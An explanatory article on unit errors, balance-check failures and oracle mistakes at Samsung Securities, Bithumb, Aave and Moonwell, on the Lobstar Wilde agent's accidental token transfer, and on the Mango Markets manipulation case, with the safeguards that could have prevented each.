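Samsung Securities had meant to pay 2.81 billion won (about $2.6 million) into 2,018 accounts, according to Oh (2026), in *‘유령 주식 배당 사고’ 삼성증권, 국민연금에 18억 배상 판결 확정*. The accounts received 2.81 billion shares instead. Bloomberg's *The $105 Billion Ghost Stock Blunder Rocking Markets in Korea* put the shares' paper value at 112.6 trillion won, or $105 billion. A unit error multiplies a payment by the ratio of the two units' values, which can far exceed the factor of ten that an extra zero adds. A share was worth about 40,000 won, so this payout was about 40,000 times too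 large.

The first sale came at 9:35 a.m. Over about 31 minutes, 22 employees placed orders to sell 12.08 million shares, and 16 of them sold 5.01 million. The price fell by as much as 11.68%. The stock exchange's automatic safeguards briefly interrupted trading seven times because the price was moving too fast, but this did not end the sales.

Oh reports that the firm got the orders stopped after 33 minutes. South Korea's financial regulator, the Financial Services Commission, says in *Measures to Improve Stock Trading System* (2018) that the firm took 37 minutes to halt trading after it recognised the error, and almost an hour to remove the shares from the accounts. If that is right, the firm knew about the error during the whole 31 minutes of selling. Like Knight Capital's staff, its employees could see the problem but had no quick way to stop it.

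### Why the system accepted shares that didn't exist

Samsung Securities had 89.3 million shares outstanding and could issue no more than 120 million, as Kim Ji-hyun reported in The Investor that month. It also owned none of its own stock. A check against any of these figures would have shown that a credit of 2.81 billion shares was impossible, but the dividend system evidently made no such check.

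The regulator also found that brokers checked their total balance of each stock but not whether it equalled the sum of their clients' holdings, so a false entry in a client's account could go unnoticed. It told them to compare the two figures every day before the market opened. That would help with errors left over from the day before, but it would miss a credit that a firm posts after the opening and clients sell within minutes.

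Brokers also had to split the dividend process into separate systems for cash and stock, and to pay cash dividends through the banks' electronic system. This is the best of the remedies because a system that can only send won can't turn a cash dividend into shares, even if someone fills in the form incorrectly.

For transfers that involve manual work, the regulator proposed a cap on each deposit, giving 5% of a company's shares and 6 billion won as examples. The average account received about 1.4 million shares, or 1.6% of the company, so the percentage cap would have let most of the deposits through if it applied to each account separately. But those shares were worth about 56 billion won, more than nine times the value cap. The value cap would have blocked the deposit to anyone who owned more than about 150 shares before the error.

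The stock exchange had a similar gap. It rejected orders for more than 5% of a company's listed shares, about 4.5 million in this case. The 22 employees together tried to sell 13.5% of the company, but they averaged 550,000 shares each, far below the threshold. The regulator said the exchange would lower the threshold.

The head of the Financial Supervisory Service, which inspects Korean financial firms, called the affair "a problem in the system" and not a simple human error, according to Aju Daily. A Seoul court also found that Samsung Securities had no internal mechanism to monitor the dividend system and no emergency plan, according to The Korea Times' *Court rules Samsung Securities must cover half of investors' damages* (2021).

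### Eight years of consequences

The regulator barred Samsung Securities from taking new clients for six months, suspended its chief executive for three months and fined it 144 million won, according to The Korea Times' *Samsung Securities ordered to partially halt operations for 6 months* (2018). The firm spent about 9.5 billion won compensating investors, according to an appeal court cited in asiae.co.kr's *Former Samsung Securities Employees Who Sold 'Ghost Stocks' Receive Increased Fines*. That is more than three times the dividend it had meant to pay. *The economic cost of a fat finger mistake*, a study in the Journal of Operational Risk, estimates that the error reduced the company's market value by $428 million.

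The largest lawsuit ended only in August 2026. The National Pension Service, a major shareholder, had sued for 29.9 billion won, and the Supreme Court upheld an award of 1.87 billion won, half of what the fund lost by selling at prices the error had pushed down.

The court went further than the lower courts, holding that the staff who handled the dividend could have foreseen that their colleagues would sell the shares, according to Choi (2026), in *'삼성증권 유령배당 사건', 국민연금 일부승소 확정[종합]*. The firm was therefore liable for its dividend staff's carelessness as their employer, even though other employees chose to sell. A bank that lets a language model post balances could face the same argument in Korea, because clients can be expected to trade on the balances they see.

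### Bithumb: 620,000 bitcoin instead of 620,000 won

At about 7 p.m. on 6 February 2026, an employee at Bithumb, South Korea's second-largest cryptocurrency exchange, entered bitcoin instead of won as the unit for a promotion's rewards. The rewards were meant to total 620,000 won ($426), but Bithumb credited its customers with about 620,000 bitcoin, worth roughly $43 billion. Since a bitcoin cost around 100 million won, the payout was about 100 million times too large.

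In the first week, The Block's *South Korea launches probe into Bithumb over $43 billion fat-finger incident* (2026) reported that "hundreds" of accounts had received the money. Lee Hyo-jin's *Bithumb's bitcoin payout blunder results in $1.6 mil. compensation* later put the number at 249, based on data that the Financial Supervisory Service and the exchanges had sent to a member of parliament. The later figure is consistent with the first and probably more accurate. By that count, the average customer should have received 2,490 won ($1.71) but instead saw a balance of 2,490 bitcoin (about $173 million).

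Bithumb held far less bitcoin than it gave away. Its chief executive, Lee Jae-won, told a parliamentary committee that the exchange had 42,000 bitcoin, although The Block reported about 46,000. Customers sold nearly 1,800 of the false bitcoin within minutes, before Bithumb froze their accounts, and the price on its platform fell 15–17%.

Jack Kim's *South Korea Crypto Exchange Bithumb Says System Flaws Led to $40 Billion Error* reports that Lee Jae-won largely blamed a lag of about 24 hours in processing transactions, which delayed updates to the exchange's record of its assets. Lee also said that Bithumb's policy was to compare each transfer with its actual holdings, that this check had failed, and that the exchange hadn't set aside the reward money in a separate account.

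The lag can't be the whole explanation, because a check against the previous day's balance would have compared 620,000 bitcoin with about 42,000 and blocked the payout. More likely, the check ran only after the credit or didn't cover promotional rewards. Bithumb hasn't said publicly which, but the difference matters to anyone who wants to copy the policy.

### What the inspectors found in April

The regulator then inspected all five of the country's main exchanges. Three of them compared their ledgers with the coins in their wallets "on a 24-hour basis", according to the Financial Services Commission's *Real-Time Balance Reconciliation and Enhanced Internal Control Required for Virtual Asset Exchanges* (2026). The phrase means once a day, as Chae (2026) makes clear in *하루 한 번 대사하던 거래소 3곳, 5월까지 5분 단위로*, but a reader could take it to mean around the clock. A language model that turned the English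 notice into a record could easily make the same mistake.

The exchanges must now make this comparison every five minutes, and an automatic kill switch must halt transactions when the mismatch is large. The regulator wanted the five-minute system in place by May. In October, Chae still described it as a future rule, so it isn't clear whether all five exchanges have it.

A five-minute check finds an error only after the false balance exists, and Bithumb's customers needed just minutes to sell. The rules for high-risk payments such as rewards matter more because they apply before the payment is made. Exchanges must keep separate accounts for these payments and automatically block any whose unit or quantity differs from the plan. A third party must check the entry, and larger payments need approval from more people at higher levels.

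The automatic check of the payment's unit against the plan would have stopped Bithumb's error, as long as the plan existed separately from the payment instruction. If software had copied both from one record that said "620,000 bitcoin", they would have matched and the check would have missed the error.

The Financial Services Commission wants exchanges to be strictly liable for users' losses from errors in their data processing, according to its *FSC Holds Meeting to Review Situations over Bithumb's Erroneous Payouts* (2026). Under such a rule, a user wouldn't have to prove that the exchange had been careless, and an exchange that used a language model couldn't defend itself by showing that the model was usually accurate.

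### Lobstar Wilde: a gift of 52 million tokens

Neither Korean error involved a language model, but in February 2026 a language model agent called Lobstar Wilde gave away its holding of a cryptocurrency. The main source is *My lobster lost $450,000 this weekend*, which the agent's developer, Nik Pash, wrote under the name pashpashpash.

Pash ran the agent on OpenClaw, software that lets a language model use tools and act by itself. He gave it an account on X and a wallet with $50,000 in SOL, the currency of the Solana blockchain, and allowed it to trade as it liked. Strangers created a token named after the agent and put 5% of the supply in its wallet. When people asked it for money online, the agent routinely bought a few hundred dollars' worth of the token and sent them what it had bought.

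The session then crashed because the name of a tool call in the conversation exceeded a 200-character limit, and the model's provider rejected every further request. Pash had to start a new session, which erased the conversation the model had been working from. Files on the agent's personality and tools survived, but the agent had never written down that it already owned about 52 million tokens.

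OpenClaw normally prompts an agent to save important facts when a conversation grows too long, but this conversation crashed before reaching that point. Pash told the agent to read its old messages, and from them it picked up the habit of giving tokens away but did not learn its wallet balance.

A user then asked for 4 SOL, about $320, to treat an uncle's tetanus. The agent bought about $300 of its token and checked its balance only after the purchase. It treated the full balance of 52 million tokens as the amount it had just bought, and sent them all.

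Other accounts give different causes. Whale Alert's *AI trading bot Lobstar Wilde accidentally sent ~53M LOBSTAR* (2026) cites observers who suspected a misplaced decimal point or a fault in the interface. The OECD's *AI Trading Bot Accidentally Transfers Entire Crypto Holdings Due to Misinterpretation* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents whose summary is itself AI-generated, attributes the transfer to a misinterpretation of the request. Pash's account is more convincing because he could read the agent's logs and it doesn't flatter him. It also explains why the agent sent exactly what the wallet held. At the price implied by Whale Alert's figures, $300 would buy about 36,000 tokens. The agent therefore sent nearly 1,500 times too many, whereas a misplaced decimal point would have produced a factor of 10, 100 or 1,000.

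The value of the gift is less certain. Pash put it at roughly $450,000, Whale Alert at $441,788, and ForkLog at about $250,000. All three are paper values, calculated by multiplying the number of tokens by a market price. The recipient sold part of the gift for only about $40,000, and selling 5% of a new token's supply would probably have pushed its price down sharply.

Pash doesn't report that anyone returned the tokens. The publicity set off a burst of trading in them, and the agent's wallet earned a fee on each trade. By the end of the day, the wallet held more than $300,000. That money came from other traders, so it was luck and not a recovery of the tokens.

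### What made recovery possible

Both Korean firms got back nearly everything they had credited by mistake, and Pash got back nothing.

| Case | Credited or sent by mistake | Sold or sent away before anyone stopped it | Share of the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Samsung Securities | 2.81 billion shares | 5.01 million shares | 0.18% |
| Bithumb | 620,000 bitcoin | about 1,790 bitcoin | 0.29% |
| Lobstar Wilde | 52.4 million tokens | 52.4 million tokens | 100% |

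The small percentages for the Korean firms are a little misleading, because each firm's customers or staff had sold more than $100 million of assets, valued at the prices before the errors. Still, both firms could delete the rest, because the false shares and bitcoin were entries in their own ledgers, like Citi's $81 trillion.

Once a recipient sells the asset, deleting the entry isn't enough, because an innocent buyer is waiting for delivery. Samsung Securities had no stock of its own to deliver, and the employees who had sold were soon buying shares back. Sellers had to wait several days to withdraw their proceeds, so the money never reached them, according to asiae.co.kr's *Former Samsung Securities Employees Convicted by Supreme Court for 'Ghost Stock' Sales*. If settlement had been instant, the firm might have had to sue to recover the money.

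Bithumb had no such delay, but it ran both the market and the ledger and could freeze its customers' accounts. The Block reported on 10 February that Bithumb said it had recovered 99.7% of the bitcoin, which is almost exactly the share that customers hadn't sold. Bithumb also recovered 93% of what they had sold, leaving about 125 bitcoin, or some $9 million, outstanding. Regulators said the sellers had a legal duty to return it. Bithumb promised to pay users 110% of what they had lost in the price fall, and by June its compensation bill had reached about 2.5 billion won ($1.6 million).

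The outcome could have been much worse. A customer credited with bitcoin that doesn't exist can withdraw real bitcoin, up to everything the exchange holds, and Bithumb can't freeze coins that have already moved to a private wallet. Bithumb held 42,000 bitcoin at the time, worth about $2.9 billion, much of which presumably belonged to other customers.

A firm that makes an error in an outside market may not be able to undo it by deleting a record. The Korean broker Hanmaek lost about 46.2 billion won in 2013 after an input error affected its automated options trading, and it went bankrupt, according to The Investor's *Supreme Court holds securities firm liable for investor losses*.

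Pash could not correct the ledger or freeze the recipient's wallet. He might have argued in court that the transfer was a mistake, but he would first have had to find the person behind the X account. That person could have replied that the transfer was a gift, like others the agent had made.

### Never credit more than is held

A rule that a firm may not credit more of an asset than it holds would have stopped both Korean errors. Samsung Securities held none of its own shares to give out, and Bithumb held one fifteenth of what it credited. Applying it doesn't require judging what the employee meant, and the rule works equally well if a language model supplies the wrong unit. But the software has to apply the rule before the balance appears in anyone's account.

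The rule should compare a payout only with assets that the firm owns and has set aside for the purpose, not with everything it holds. If Bithumb's promotion had been worth 40,000 won and the employee had made the same mistake, the rule would have allowed a credit of 40,000 bitcoin because the exchange's wallets held 42,000, even though most of those coins probably belonged to customers. If Bithumb had paid only from a reward account containing 620,000 won, there would have been no bitcoin in the account to send.

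Most misreadings of a corporate action are too small for the rule to catch. A custodian that credits a client with 5,000 shares instead of 4,000 after a four-for-one split may hold millions of the same share for other clients, so the rule would miss the extra 1,000. The Korean regulator's stricter test requires clients' balances to add up to exactly what the firm holds. It would reveal the extra 1,000, or a shortfall if the client received only 3,000, provided the firm's own total doesn't come from the same misread record.

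Checking whether the dividend terms were plausible would have taken even less effort at Samsung Securities. A dividend of 1,000 won on a share worth 40,000 won is an ordinary yield of 2.5%, but a dividend of 1,000 new shares for each old one would multiply the number of shares by 1,001. Software could hold any dividend above, say, ten new shares for each old one until a person confirmed it, and this would delay few genuine payouts.

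### Spending limits for an agent

The rule wouldn't have stopped Lobstar Wilde's transfer, because the agent owned every token it sent. The transfer was valid except that it was about 1,500 times larger than the gift the agent had set out to make.

Pash had put only $50,000 in the wallet, which is a sensible way to cap losses as long as no other funds come in. But strangers had given the agent tokens with a paper value nine times as large, and it could spend those too.

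A cap of $500 on each transfer would have stopped the gift if the wallet's software had enforced it and worked out the tokens' value itself. The same limit in the agent's instructions would probably not have stopped it. The instructions would still have been in place after the crash, but the agent mistook the 52 million tokens for a $300 purchase, so it would have concluded that the transfer was within the limit.

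A token that is a few days old is hard to price, but a cap on the share of a holding that can be sent in one transfer doesn't require a price. The agent's usual gift was less than 0.1% of its tokens, so a limit of 1% per transfer would have allowed the gift and blocked the transfer of the whole balance. The limit would be inconvenient for an agent that buys a token it didn't already hold and passes it on, because that transfer would be 100% of its holding.

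The most exact check is to subtract the balance before the purchase from the balance after it. Software that did this would have found a difference of about 36,000 tokens and could have refused to send more. Pash himself mentions checking the balance before and after a transaction as one of the habits that protect people who build agents. The software should read both balances from the blockchain rather than from the agent's memory, which failed in this case.

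None of these limits would stop an agent from making the same modest gift a thousand times, so a cap on each transfer needs to be paired with a cap on the daily total. In some newer payment schemes, the owner signs such limits in advance, and a payment above them isn't valid. An owner could also delay large transfers by an hour to give a person time to cancel them. Pash noticed the mistake only when people began to tag him online, and by then the transfer was final.

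## Automated updates that liquidated sound loans at Aave and Moonwell

An agent like Lobstar Wilde can lose only what is in its own wallet, but a wrong number in a lending program can make other people lose their collateral. This happened twice on public blockchains in early 2026. The lending service Moonwell recorded a price that was 99.9% too low on 15 February, and its larger rival Aave recorded one that was less than 3% too low on 10 March. In both cases, automated traders immediately began seizing collateral.

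No source shows that a language model produced the Aave update, so the case is evidence about unreviewed automation in general. At Moonwell, a language model helped write the code that caused the wrong price, but it had no part in running the market, and people approved the code before it took effect.

### Why a 3% error can liquidate a loan

On Aave, a borrower deposits one cryptocurrency as collateral and borrows another. Aave's *Health Factor* explains how the program decides whether a loan is safe:

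health factor = value of collateral × liquidation threshold ÷ debt

Aave's token holders set the threshold for each asset by vote. If the health factor drops below 1, anyone may repay part of the debt and take collateral of the same value plus a bonus. The traders who do this, called liquidators, mostly use bots because they compete to be first.

Most loans can absorb a small pricing error. In Aave's example, someone deposits ether (ETH) worth $10,000 with a liquidation threshold of 80% and borrows $6,000, which gives a health factor of 1.33. If Aave recorded the collateral at 3% below its true price, the health factor would still be 1.29.

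The loans liquidated on 10 March had a much smaller safety margin. The borrowers had deposited wstETH, a token representing ETH that earns rewards through the staking service Lido, and had borrowed ETH against it. Each wstETH is worth a slowly growing amount of ETH, about 1.2288 that morning. A borrower can swap the borrowed ETH for more wstETH, deposit that and borrow again, earning rewards on many times their own money. Because the prices of the two tokens normally move together, Aave allows unusually large loans relative to the collateral in a setting called E-Mode.

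*Add WETH to the rsETH LST E-Mode on Aave Core Instance*, a proposal from late 2025, lists the terms for such loans on Aave's main Ethereum market: a maximum loan of 93% of the collateral's value, a liquidation threshold of 95% and a liquidation bonus of 1%. A borrower with 100 wstETH, worth 122.88 ETH, could borrow up to 114.28 ETH. At that maximum, the health factor would be 122.88 × 0.95 ÷ 114.28, or 1.02.

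On 10 March Aave's recorded rate fell to 1.1939, which valued the collateral at 119.39 ETH and lowered the health factor to 0.99. At that level Aave lets a liquidator repay up to half the debt, or 57.14 ETH. With the 1% bonus, the liquidator receives 57.14 × 1.01 ÷ 1.1939, or 48.3 wstETH, which is really worth 59.4 ETH. A price error of under 3% has therefore lost the borrower about 2.3 ETH, more than a quarter of the 8.6 ETH of their own money in the position.

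Leverage can go even higher. TokenLogic (2025), in *[ARFC] LRT and wstETH Unification*, calculated that a borrower with a health factor of 1.01 holds collateral worth 16.83 times their own money at a 95% liquidation threshold. At the 96.5% threshold it proposed for Prime, a second Aave market, the figure is 22.44 times.

### How Aave's price cap fell below the market

Aave doesn't simply accept the exchange rate for wstETH. It applies a cap, so that nobody can inflate the rate and borrow against value that doesn't exist. If the live rate is above the cap, Aave uses the cap. A program called CAPO calculates it from three stored settings:

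cap = stored ratio + growth allowance per second × time since the stored timestamp

The stored ratio is meant to be a true exchange rate from the recent past, and the timestamp records when it applied. Chaos Labs, a company that managed risk for Aave, explained in *[ARFC] Dynamic Calibration of CAPO Parameters via Risk Oracles* that both need refreshing because the allowance exceeds wstETH's real growth. An old snapshot therefore lets the cap drift far above the market, which weakens the protection. In July 2025 the company proposed that software make these updates automatically, and Aave's token holders agreed. The proposal calls the software an "autonomous agent", but the method it describes consists of formulas and statistical rules.

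According to Chaos Labs' *Post-Mortem*, the stored ratio for wstETH was about 1.1572, and the agent calculated that it should be 1.2282, the true rate seven days earlier. But the smart contract let the ratio rise by at most 3% every three days, so the agent submitted the highest value allowed, 1.1919 (1.1572 × 1.03).

The timestamp had no matching limit, so it moved to seven days before the update, as if the ratio had reached its target of 1.2282. CAPO therefore started from 1.1919, added a week's growth of about 0.002 and set the cap at 1.1939. The live rate of 1.2288 was above the cap, so Aave used the cap and valued all wstETH about 2.84% too low. If the ratio had reached its target, the cap would have been about 1.2303, just above the live rate.

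A smaller ratio had to be paired with an older timestamp. At the growth allowance these figures imply, the cap would have been 1.2303 only if the timestamp had been more than four months old. Keeping the old settings would also have been harmless to borrowers, because the old cap was too high to affect them.

The 3% limit was meant to stop a faulty or compromised operator from raising the ratio too quickly. The looser limit proposed in July 2025, 5% every 14 days, would have reduced the damage but not prevented it. It would have permitted a ratio of 1.2151 and a cap roughly 1% below the market, still enough to liquidate the most leveraged loans.

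The error came from capping one of two interdependent values while accepting the other. If any value in such an update breaks a limit, the safe response is to reject the whole update. The same problem could arise with the four-for-one stock split. If a lender's software limited any price change to 10% but accepted the new share count, a holder of 1,000 shares at $400 would appear to own 4,000 shares at $360, and could borrow against $1.44 million of stock actually worth $400,000.

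### Two minutes of liquidations

The token holders' authorisation took effect on the morning of 10 March, and the agent sent its first update about two hours later. According to Rekt's anonymous article *Aave*, a second automated system executed the update one Ethereum block (about 12 seconds) later, without manual review.

LlamaRisk, another risk adviser, is funded partly by Aave's token holders. Its *wstETH Chaos Labs Risk Oracle Failure* (2026) reports that the first liquidations came in the same block as the update, at about 11:46 UTC, and that there were 47 within two minutes. They hit 34 accounts and took about 10,938 wstETH. One block earlier, all of these borrowers had a health factor above 1.

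Chaos Labs had paused its automatic updates by 13:13. Staff with delegated authority restored the correct price by hand at 15:54, a little over four hours after the error, without waiting for a vote. That was fast for blockchain governance, but the liquidations had ended hours earlier.

According to Rekt, Aave's founder, Stani Kulechov, said that the affected positions were "already close to their liquidation thresholds". That is true, but the borrowers were less careless than it suggests. The error exposed loans with a health factor below 1.0288, and Aave allowed borrowers to open loans with a health factor as low as 1.0215.

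### What the loss figures measure

The Block's *Aave suffers oracle glitch, triggering $26 million in unfair wstETH liquidations* (2026) says that 34 accounts lost "a combined $26 million". This is the size of the liquidated loans. The borrowers lost their collateral, but they also no longer owed the debts that liquidators had repaid, so their real loss was about $1 million. Several other figures are in circulation, and they measure different things:

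| Figure | What it measures |
|---|---|
| $26.6 million | Debt that liquidators repaid |
| $27.6 million | Collateral that liquidators took |
| $1.03 million | Borrowers' loss, in dollars |
| 512 ETH | Borrowers' loss, in ETH |
| 499 ETH | The part of that loss that went to liquidators |
| 345 ETH | Chaos Labs' estimate of the most Aave's treasury would have to pay |
| 317 ETH | The treasury's cost after a later recovery |

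About three quarters of the borrowers' loss came from the wrong price, which gave liquidators more wstETH for each ETH they repaid. The rest was the ordinary 1% bonus, charged on loans that should never have been open to liquidation. Aave took about 13 ETH of the bonus as its fee, which accounts for the gap between 512 and 499 ETH.

TokenLogic (2026), in *[Direct To AIP] wstETH CAPO Oracle Incident User Reimbursement*, proposed that the treasury refund the borrowers in full and put the net cost at about 358 ETH. Chaos Labs' lower figure of 345 ETH probably comes from subtracting the 13 ETH fee from a total that already excluded it.

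Part of the money was recovered. A trader had paid to place a liquidation directly behind the faulty update, and the auction that sells such places gives 90% of the proceeds by default to whoever sent the transaction in front. The sender was a Chainlink computer that executed updates for Aave. It received about 141 ETH, which Chainlink agreed to hand over. BGD Labs, the firm that designed CAPO, then persuaded one of the traders to return another 41.62 ETH.

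The other liquidators had followed the program's rules, and the collateral was already in their own wallets. Nobody could take it back by correcting an entry, as Bithumb did with most of its false bitcoin.

One delegate, who votes on behalf of other token holders, supported refunding the borrowers but wanted the responsible contractor to repay the treasury. Otherwise, the delegate argued, contractors would have no financial reason to test their systems properly. Chaos Labs accepted responsibility for operating the software, but under its plan the treasury would still pay whatever part of the refunds the recovered money didn't cover.

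### An edge case, or a predictable first failure

*Post-Mortem*, by Chaos Labs, calls the cause a "narrow edge case". Chaos Labs' systems had made thousands of parameter updates for Aave without incident, and CAPO had worked for about two years without wrongly lowering a price. The failure required a stored ratio that nobody had updated for over a year. wstETH's rate rises by 0.06% to 0.08% in a normal week, so an agent that updated the ratio regularly would never come near the 3% limit, but this time the agent had to make up 6.1% at once.

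The arithmetic is right, but the long record of safe updates is weak evidence about this agent, because it had never made one before. Chaos Labs had proposed the agent because people weren't refreshing the ratios often enough, so its first update was the one most likely to involve a stale ratio and a large gap. An ordinary test of the agent on the settings it was about to change would have covered this "edge case".

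Rekt, citing an outside observer, reports that the software had computed a similar mismatch about a month earlier, before the agent was connected to Aave. If that is correct, someone could have found the fault from the output alone, before any loan was at risk.

In *Post-Mortem*, LlamaRisk blamed the off-chain software, which runs on Chaos Labs' own computers. The smart contract's 3% limit was fixed and public, and the software was supposed to produce updates that worked within it. LlamaRisk argued that a simulation would have exposed the problem, since the same inputs would always produce the same result.

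It also complained that outsiders couldn't check the off-chain code. Anyone can read the smart contract and see the values it receives, but only Chaos Labs could see how its software had produced them. Two weeks earlier, according to LlamaRisk, another Chaos Labs system had kept an interest-rate setting below its published minimum for more than 125 hours.

LlamaRisk is not neutral, because it competes for influence over Aave's risk decisions and used the incident to ask for the power to co-sign updates. It had also supported the automation in July 2025, although it warned then that a cap set too low would undervalue people's collateral. Anyone can still check its main technical claim by comparing the cap of 1.1939 with the market rate of 1.2288, and Chaos Labs has in effect conceded the point by promising to add that comparison.

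### Simulation, co-signing and circuit breakers

To simulate an update, an operator copies the current state of the blockchain, applies the update to the copy and examines the result. LlamaRisk suggested checking whether the cap would override the live rate. A broader check could count the loans that the update would expose to liquidation. A count of 34 in a calm market should have been enough reason to hold the update.

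This kind of check is also useful for language models because it examines the effect of an output, regardless of how the software produced it. Before releasing a record of the four-for-one split, a bank could apply the record to a copy of its books and compare the value of each client's stake before and after.

However, the comparison needs a tight tolerance. A borrower who took Aave's maximum loan could be liquidated if the price fell by more than 2.1%. A rule that blocked price changes of more than 5% would have let the faulty update through.

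Chaos Labs also planned for its software to choose a timestamp that fits whatever ratio the contract will accept. If reaching the target would take too many steps, the system would escalate the update to people with authority to make the change directly. The company was also talking with BGD Labs about further limits inside the smart contract.

Besides its own co-signing role, LlamaRisk asked for a public review of every new agent that would consider the most extreme update the agent's limits allow. For this agent, reviewers would have had to consider what happens when the ratio hits its 3% limit and the timestamp keeps moving. Such a review seems more valuable than the extra signature, because a co-signer who was shown a ratio of 1.1919 and a date seven days old might well have approved both, as Citibank's reviewers approved a payment screen that looked right to them.

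Some community members asked for a circuit breaker that would pause liquidations if a price dropped abnormally. Chaos Labs objected that this could interfere with CAPO's purpose, since the cap must sometimes be below the live rate to reject a manipulated price.

The objection is sound against a breaker that trips whenever the cap is below the live rate, but weaker against one that trips only when a change of settings lowers the price Aave uses. During a manipulation, the live rate jumps and the cap limits how far Aave's price can rise, but Aave's price doesn't fall. On 10 March, the live rate was steady and Aave's price fell in the same block as the update. A breaker could distinguish these two patterns, although staff would need a way to override it if they had to lower an inflated price. Any pause in liquidations also puts lenders at risk, because a genuine price fall could leave loans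 without enough collateral before the pause ends.

### Moonwell's missing multiplication

Moonwell's error was far larger and much simpler. Its borrowers used cbETH, Coinbase's token for staked ether, as collateral. One cbETH was worth about 1.12 ETH, and multiplying that ratio by the dollar price of ETH gives a price of about $2,200. On 15 February a scheduled change switched Moonwell to a new price source that left out the multiplication, so the program priced cbETH at about $1.12.

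A liquidator could now repay about a dollar of someone's debt and receive a token worth $2,200. Protos' *DeFi, meet Claude* reports that liquidators took 1,096 cbETH and that Moonwell was left with $1.78 million of bad debt (loans no longer backed by collateral).

Aave had no bad debt because its error was small enough for the collateral to cover the loans. Suppose a Moonwell borrower had deposited one cbETH, worth $2,200, and borrowed $1,500. After the liquidation, the borrower still owes about $1,499 but has no collateral left to recover, and so has no reason to repay. The borrower loses the $2,200 token but keeps the $1,500, for a net loss of $700. Moonwell's lenders lose $1,499. The liquidator gains the sum of these losses, about $2,199.

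Other people used the error to borrow instead. They deposited a little collateral and took out cbETH, which the program valued at $1.12 per token. Rekt's *Moonwell*, also anonymous, lists cbETH as the largest item in the bad debt, at $1.03 million.

The $1.78 million doesn't include what borrowers lost. MEXC, a cryptocurrency exchange, put those losses at about $2.68 million for 181 borrowers in its summary of Moonwell's recovery plan. The 1,096 tokens in the first count were worth about $2.4 million, so the larger figure must include later liquidations or value the losses differently. Under the plan, borrowers would share about $310,000 at once and would depend on Moonwell's future income for the rest, paid over 12 months. Aave's borrowers, by contrast, were promised a full refund from an existing treasury. Moonwell's plan still needed a vote when The Cryptonomist (2026) described it on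 19 February.

### What Claude contributed

A Moonwell developer had submitted the faulty change along with several pieces of code marked as co-authored by Claude Opus 4.6. The security auditor Pashov drew attention to this, and many people online took it as proof that AI-written code had caused the loss. *AI-Generated Code Error Causes $1.78M Loss in DeFi Protocol Moonwell*, a machine-written entry in the OECD's incident database, lists the loss as an AI incident and adds that a human developer could have made the same error.

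Pashov told Cointelegraph, in *Moonwell hit by $1.78M exploit as AI vibe coding debate reaches DeFi*, that he had linked the case to Claude because of the co-authored code, but he warned against treating the flaw as unique to AI. He later said even senior developers could have made the mistake, and he blamed Moonwell's testing, according to Web3 Is Going Just Great's *Moonwell lending protocol suffers $1.78 million loss after second oracle misconfiguration*.

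The evidence supports the softer view. The changes Rekt attributes to Claude are other repairs, such as removing unused code and avoiding a duplicate installation. They show that Claude worked on the same code without flagging the error, but not that it wrote the faulty price setting. Claude also added a test that the reported price was greater than zero, which $1.12 passes.

GitHub's Copilot, another AI tool, reviewed all four changed files and left four comments, none of them about the price. A human review also missed the error, and Moonwell's token holders then approved the change with 99.1% of the votes cast. The vote probably added very little protection, because the change covered many markets at once and a voter would have had to work out the resulting price of each asset to notice that one was wrong.

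Mikko Ohtamaa, a developer at the firm Trading Strategy, pointed out that automated tests catch this kind of error regardless of who wrote the code. Moonwell had tests, but none checked whether a price was sensible. A few lines of code could have stopped the change by pausing any new price source whose price differed from the old one's by more than half. Moonwell had good reason to add such a rule, because three months earlier it had accepted a price of more than 1.6 million ETH for one unit of a different token and was left with $3.7 million of bad debt.

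### Five days to correct a price

Moonwell's risk manager, Anthias Labs, noticed the error within four minutes and cut the amount of cbETH that people could borrow to almost nothing. That stopped new loans at the false price, but not the liquidation of existing ones. To correct the price, Moonwell had to hold a vote and then observe a compulsory waiting period, which together took five days. No one could shorten this process. According to MEXC, liquidations went on until 18 February.

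Lending services impose such delays because whoever controls the settings can take everyone's money, and a waiting period gives users time to notice a hostile change and withdraw. But the delay also applied to a change that only restored a correct price. The faulty change had gone through the same waiting period, but nobody used that time to check the price it would produce.

Moonwell could avoid this and still keep the delay for new settings by letting a small group immediately restore the previous price source or pause liquidations in a single market. The group's members could abuse even these powers, for instance by pausing liquidations to protect their own loans, so any pause would need to expire after a day or two. This arrangement would have saved the borrowers whom liquidators reached on the second and third days, but not those who lost their collateral in the first block. At Aave,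 all 47 liquidations took place within two minutes, too fast for any human response.

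## Manipulated prices and disputed votes on blockchains

A lending program can lose money even when its recorded price matches the market. At Aave and Moonwell, software had miscalculated the price, but in other cases the oracle correctly copied a market price that somebody had pushed far above what the asset was worth.

Suppose a token usually trades at $1, and somebody pays $100 each for a handful of them. The latest price is now $100, so an oracle that reports $100 is accurate. A holder of 100,000 tokens appears to have $10 million, although nobody else would pay more than about $100,000 for them. If a program lends $5 million against these tokens, the borrower can keep the money and leave the lenders with only the tokens. Signing the price report or having several language models read it wouldn't help, because the number in it is already accurate.

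### Mango Markets and the $110 million loan

Mango Markets was a trading and lending platform on the Solana blockchain. In October 2022, Avraham Eisenberg traded with himself to raise the price of the platform's token, MNGO. Mango's program then valued his MNGO contracts so highly that it let him borrow about $110 million in other cryptocurrencies. He called this a "successful and legal trading strategy", according to DL News' *Prosecutors appeal acquittal of Mango Markets exploiter Avraham Eisenberg*. After negotiations, he returned about $67 million, and Mango's token holders voted not to pursue him for the rest.

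That bargain didn't bind the US government, which charged him in January 2023. After a nine-day trial in April 2024, a jury convicted him of commodities fraud, commodities manipulation and wire fraud. On 23 May 2025 the trial judge, Arun Subramanian, overturned all three convictions, as TRM Labs' *Federal Judge Overturns All Criminal Convictions in Mango Markets Case* reports.

The judge vacated the two commodities convictions because prosecutors had brought those charges in the wrong place. Eisenberg had traded from Puerto Rico, with too little connection to the New York district where the trial took place. The Justice Department could therefore still retry him on both charges, according to Bloomberg Law's *Crypto Trader’s Convictions Vacated in Mango Markets Fraud Case* (2025). The judge acquitted him of wire fraud because the evidence didn't show that he had told Mango anything false.

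Prosecutors have appealed the acquittal. They can do so because an appeals court could restore the jury's earlier guilty verdict without a second trial. Their brief of 22 December 2025 appears to be the latest reported step in the case.

### Fraud, permission and the word "borrow"

The wire fraud charge depended on what Eisenberg had communicated by pressing a button marked "borrow". Prosecutors argued that this gave the impression that his collateral was valuable. Judge Subramanian replied that Mango had measured the collateral's value itself, so Eisenberg hadn't misrepresented it. The judge also found no promise to repay, because Mango had no terms of service and, in his view, the button could just as well have read "access collateral".

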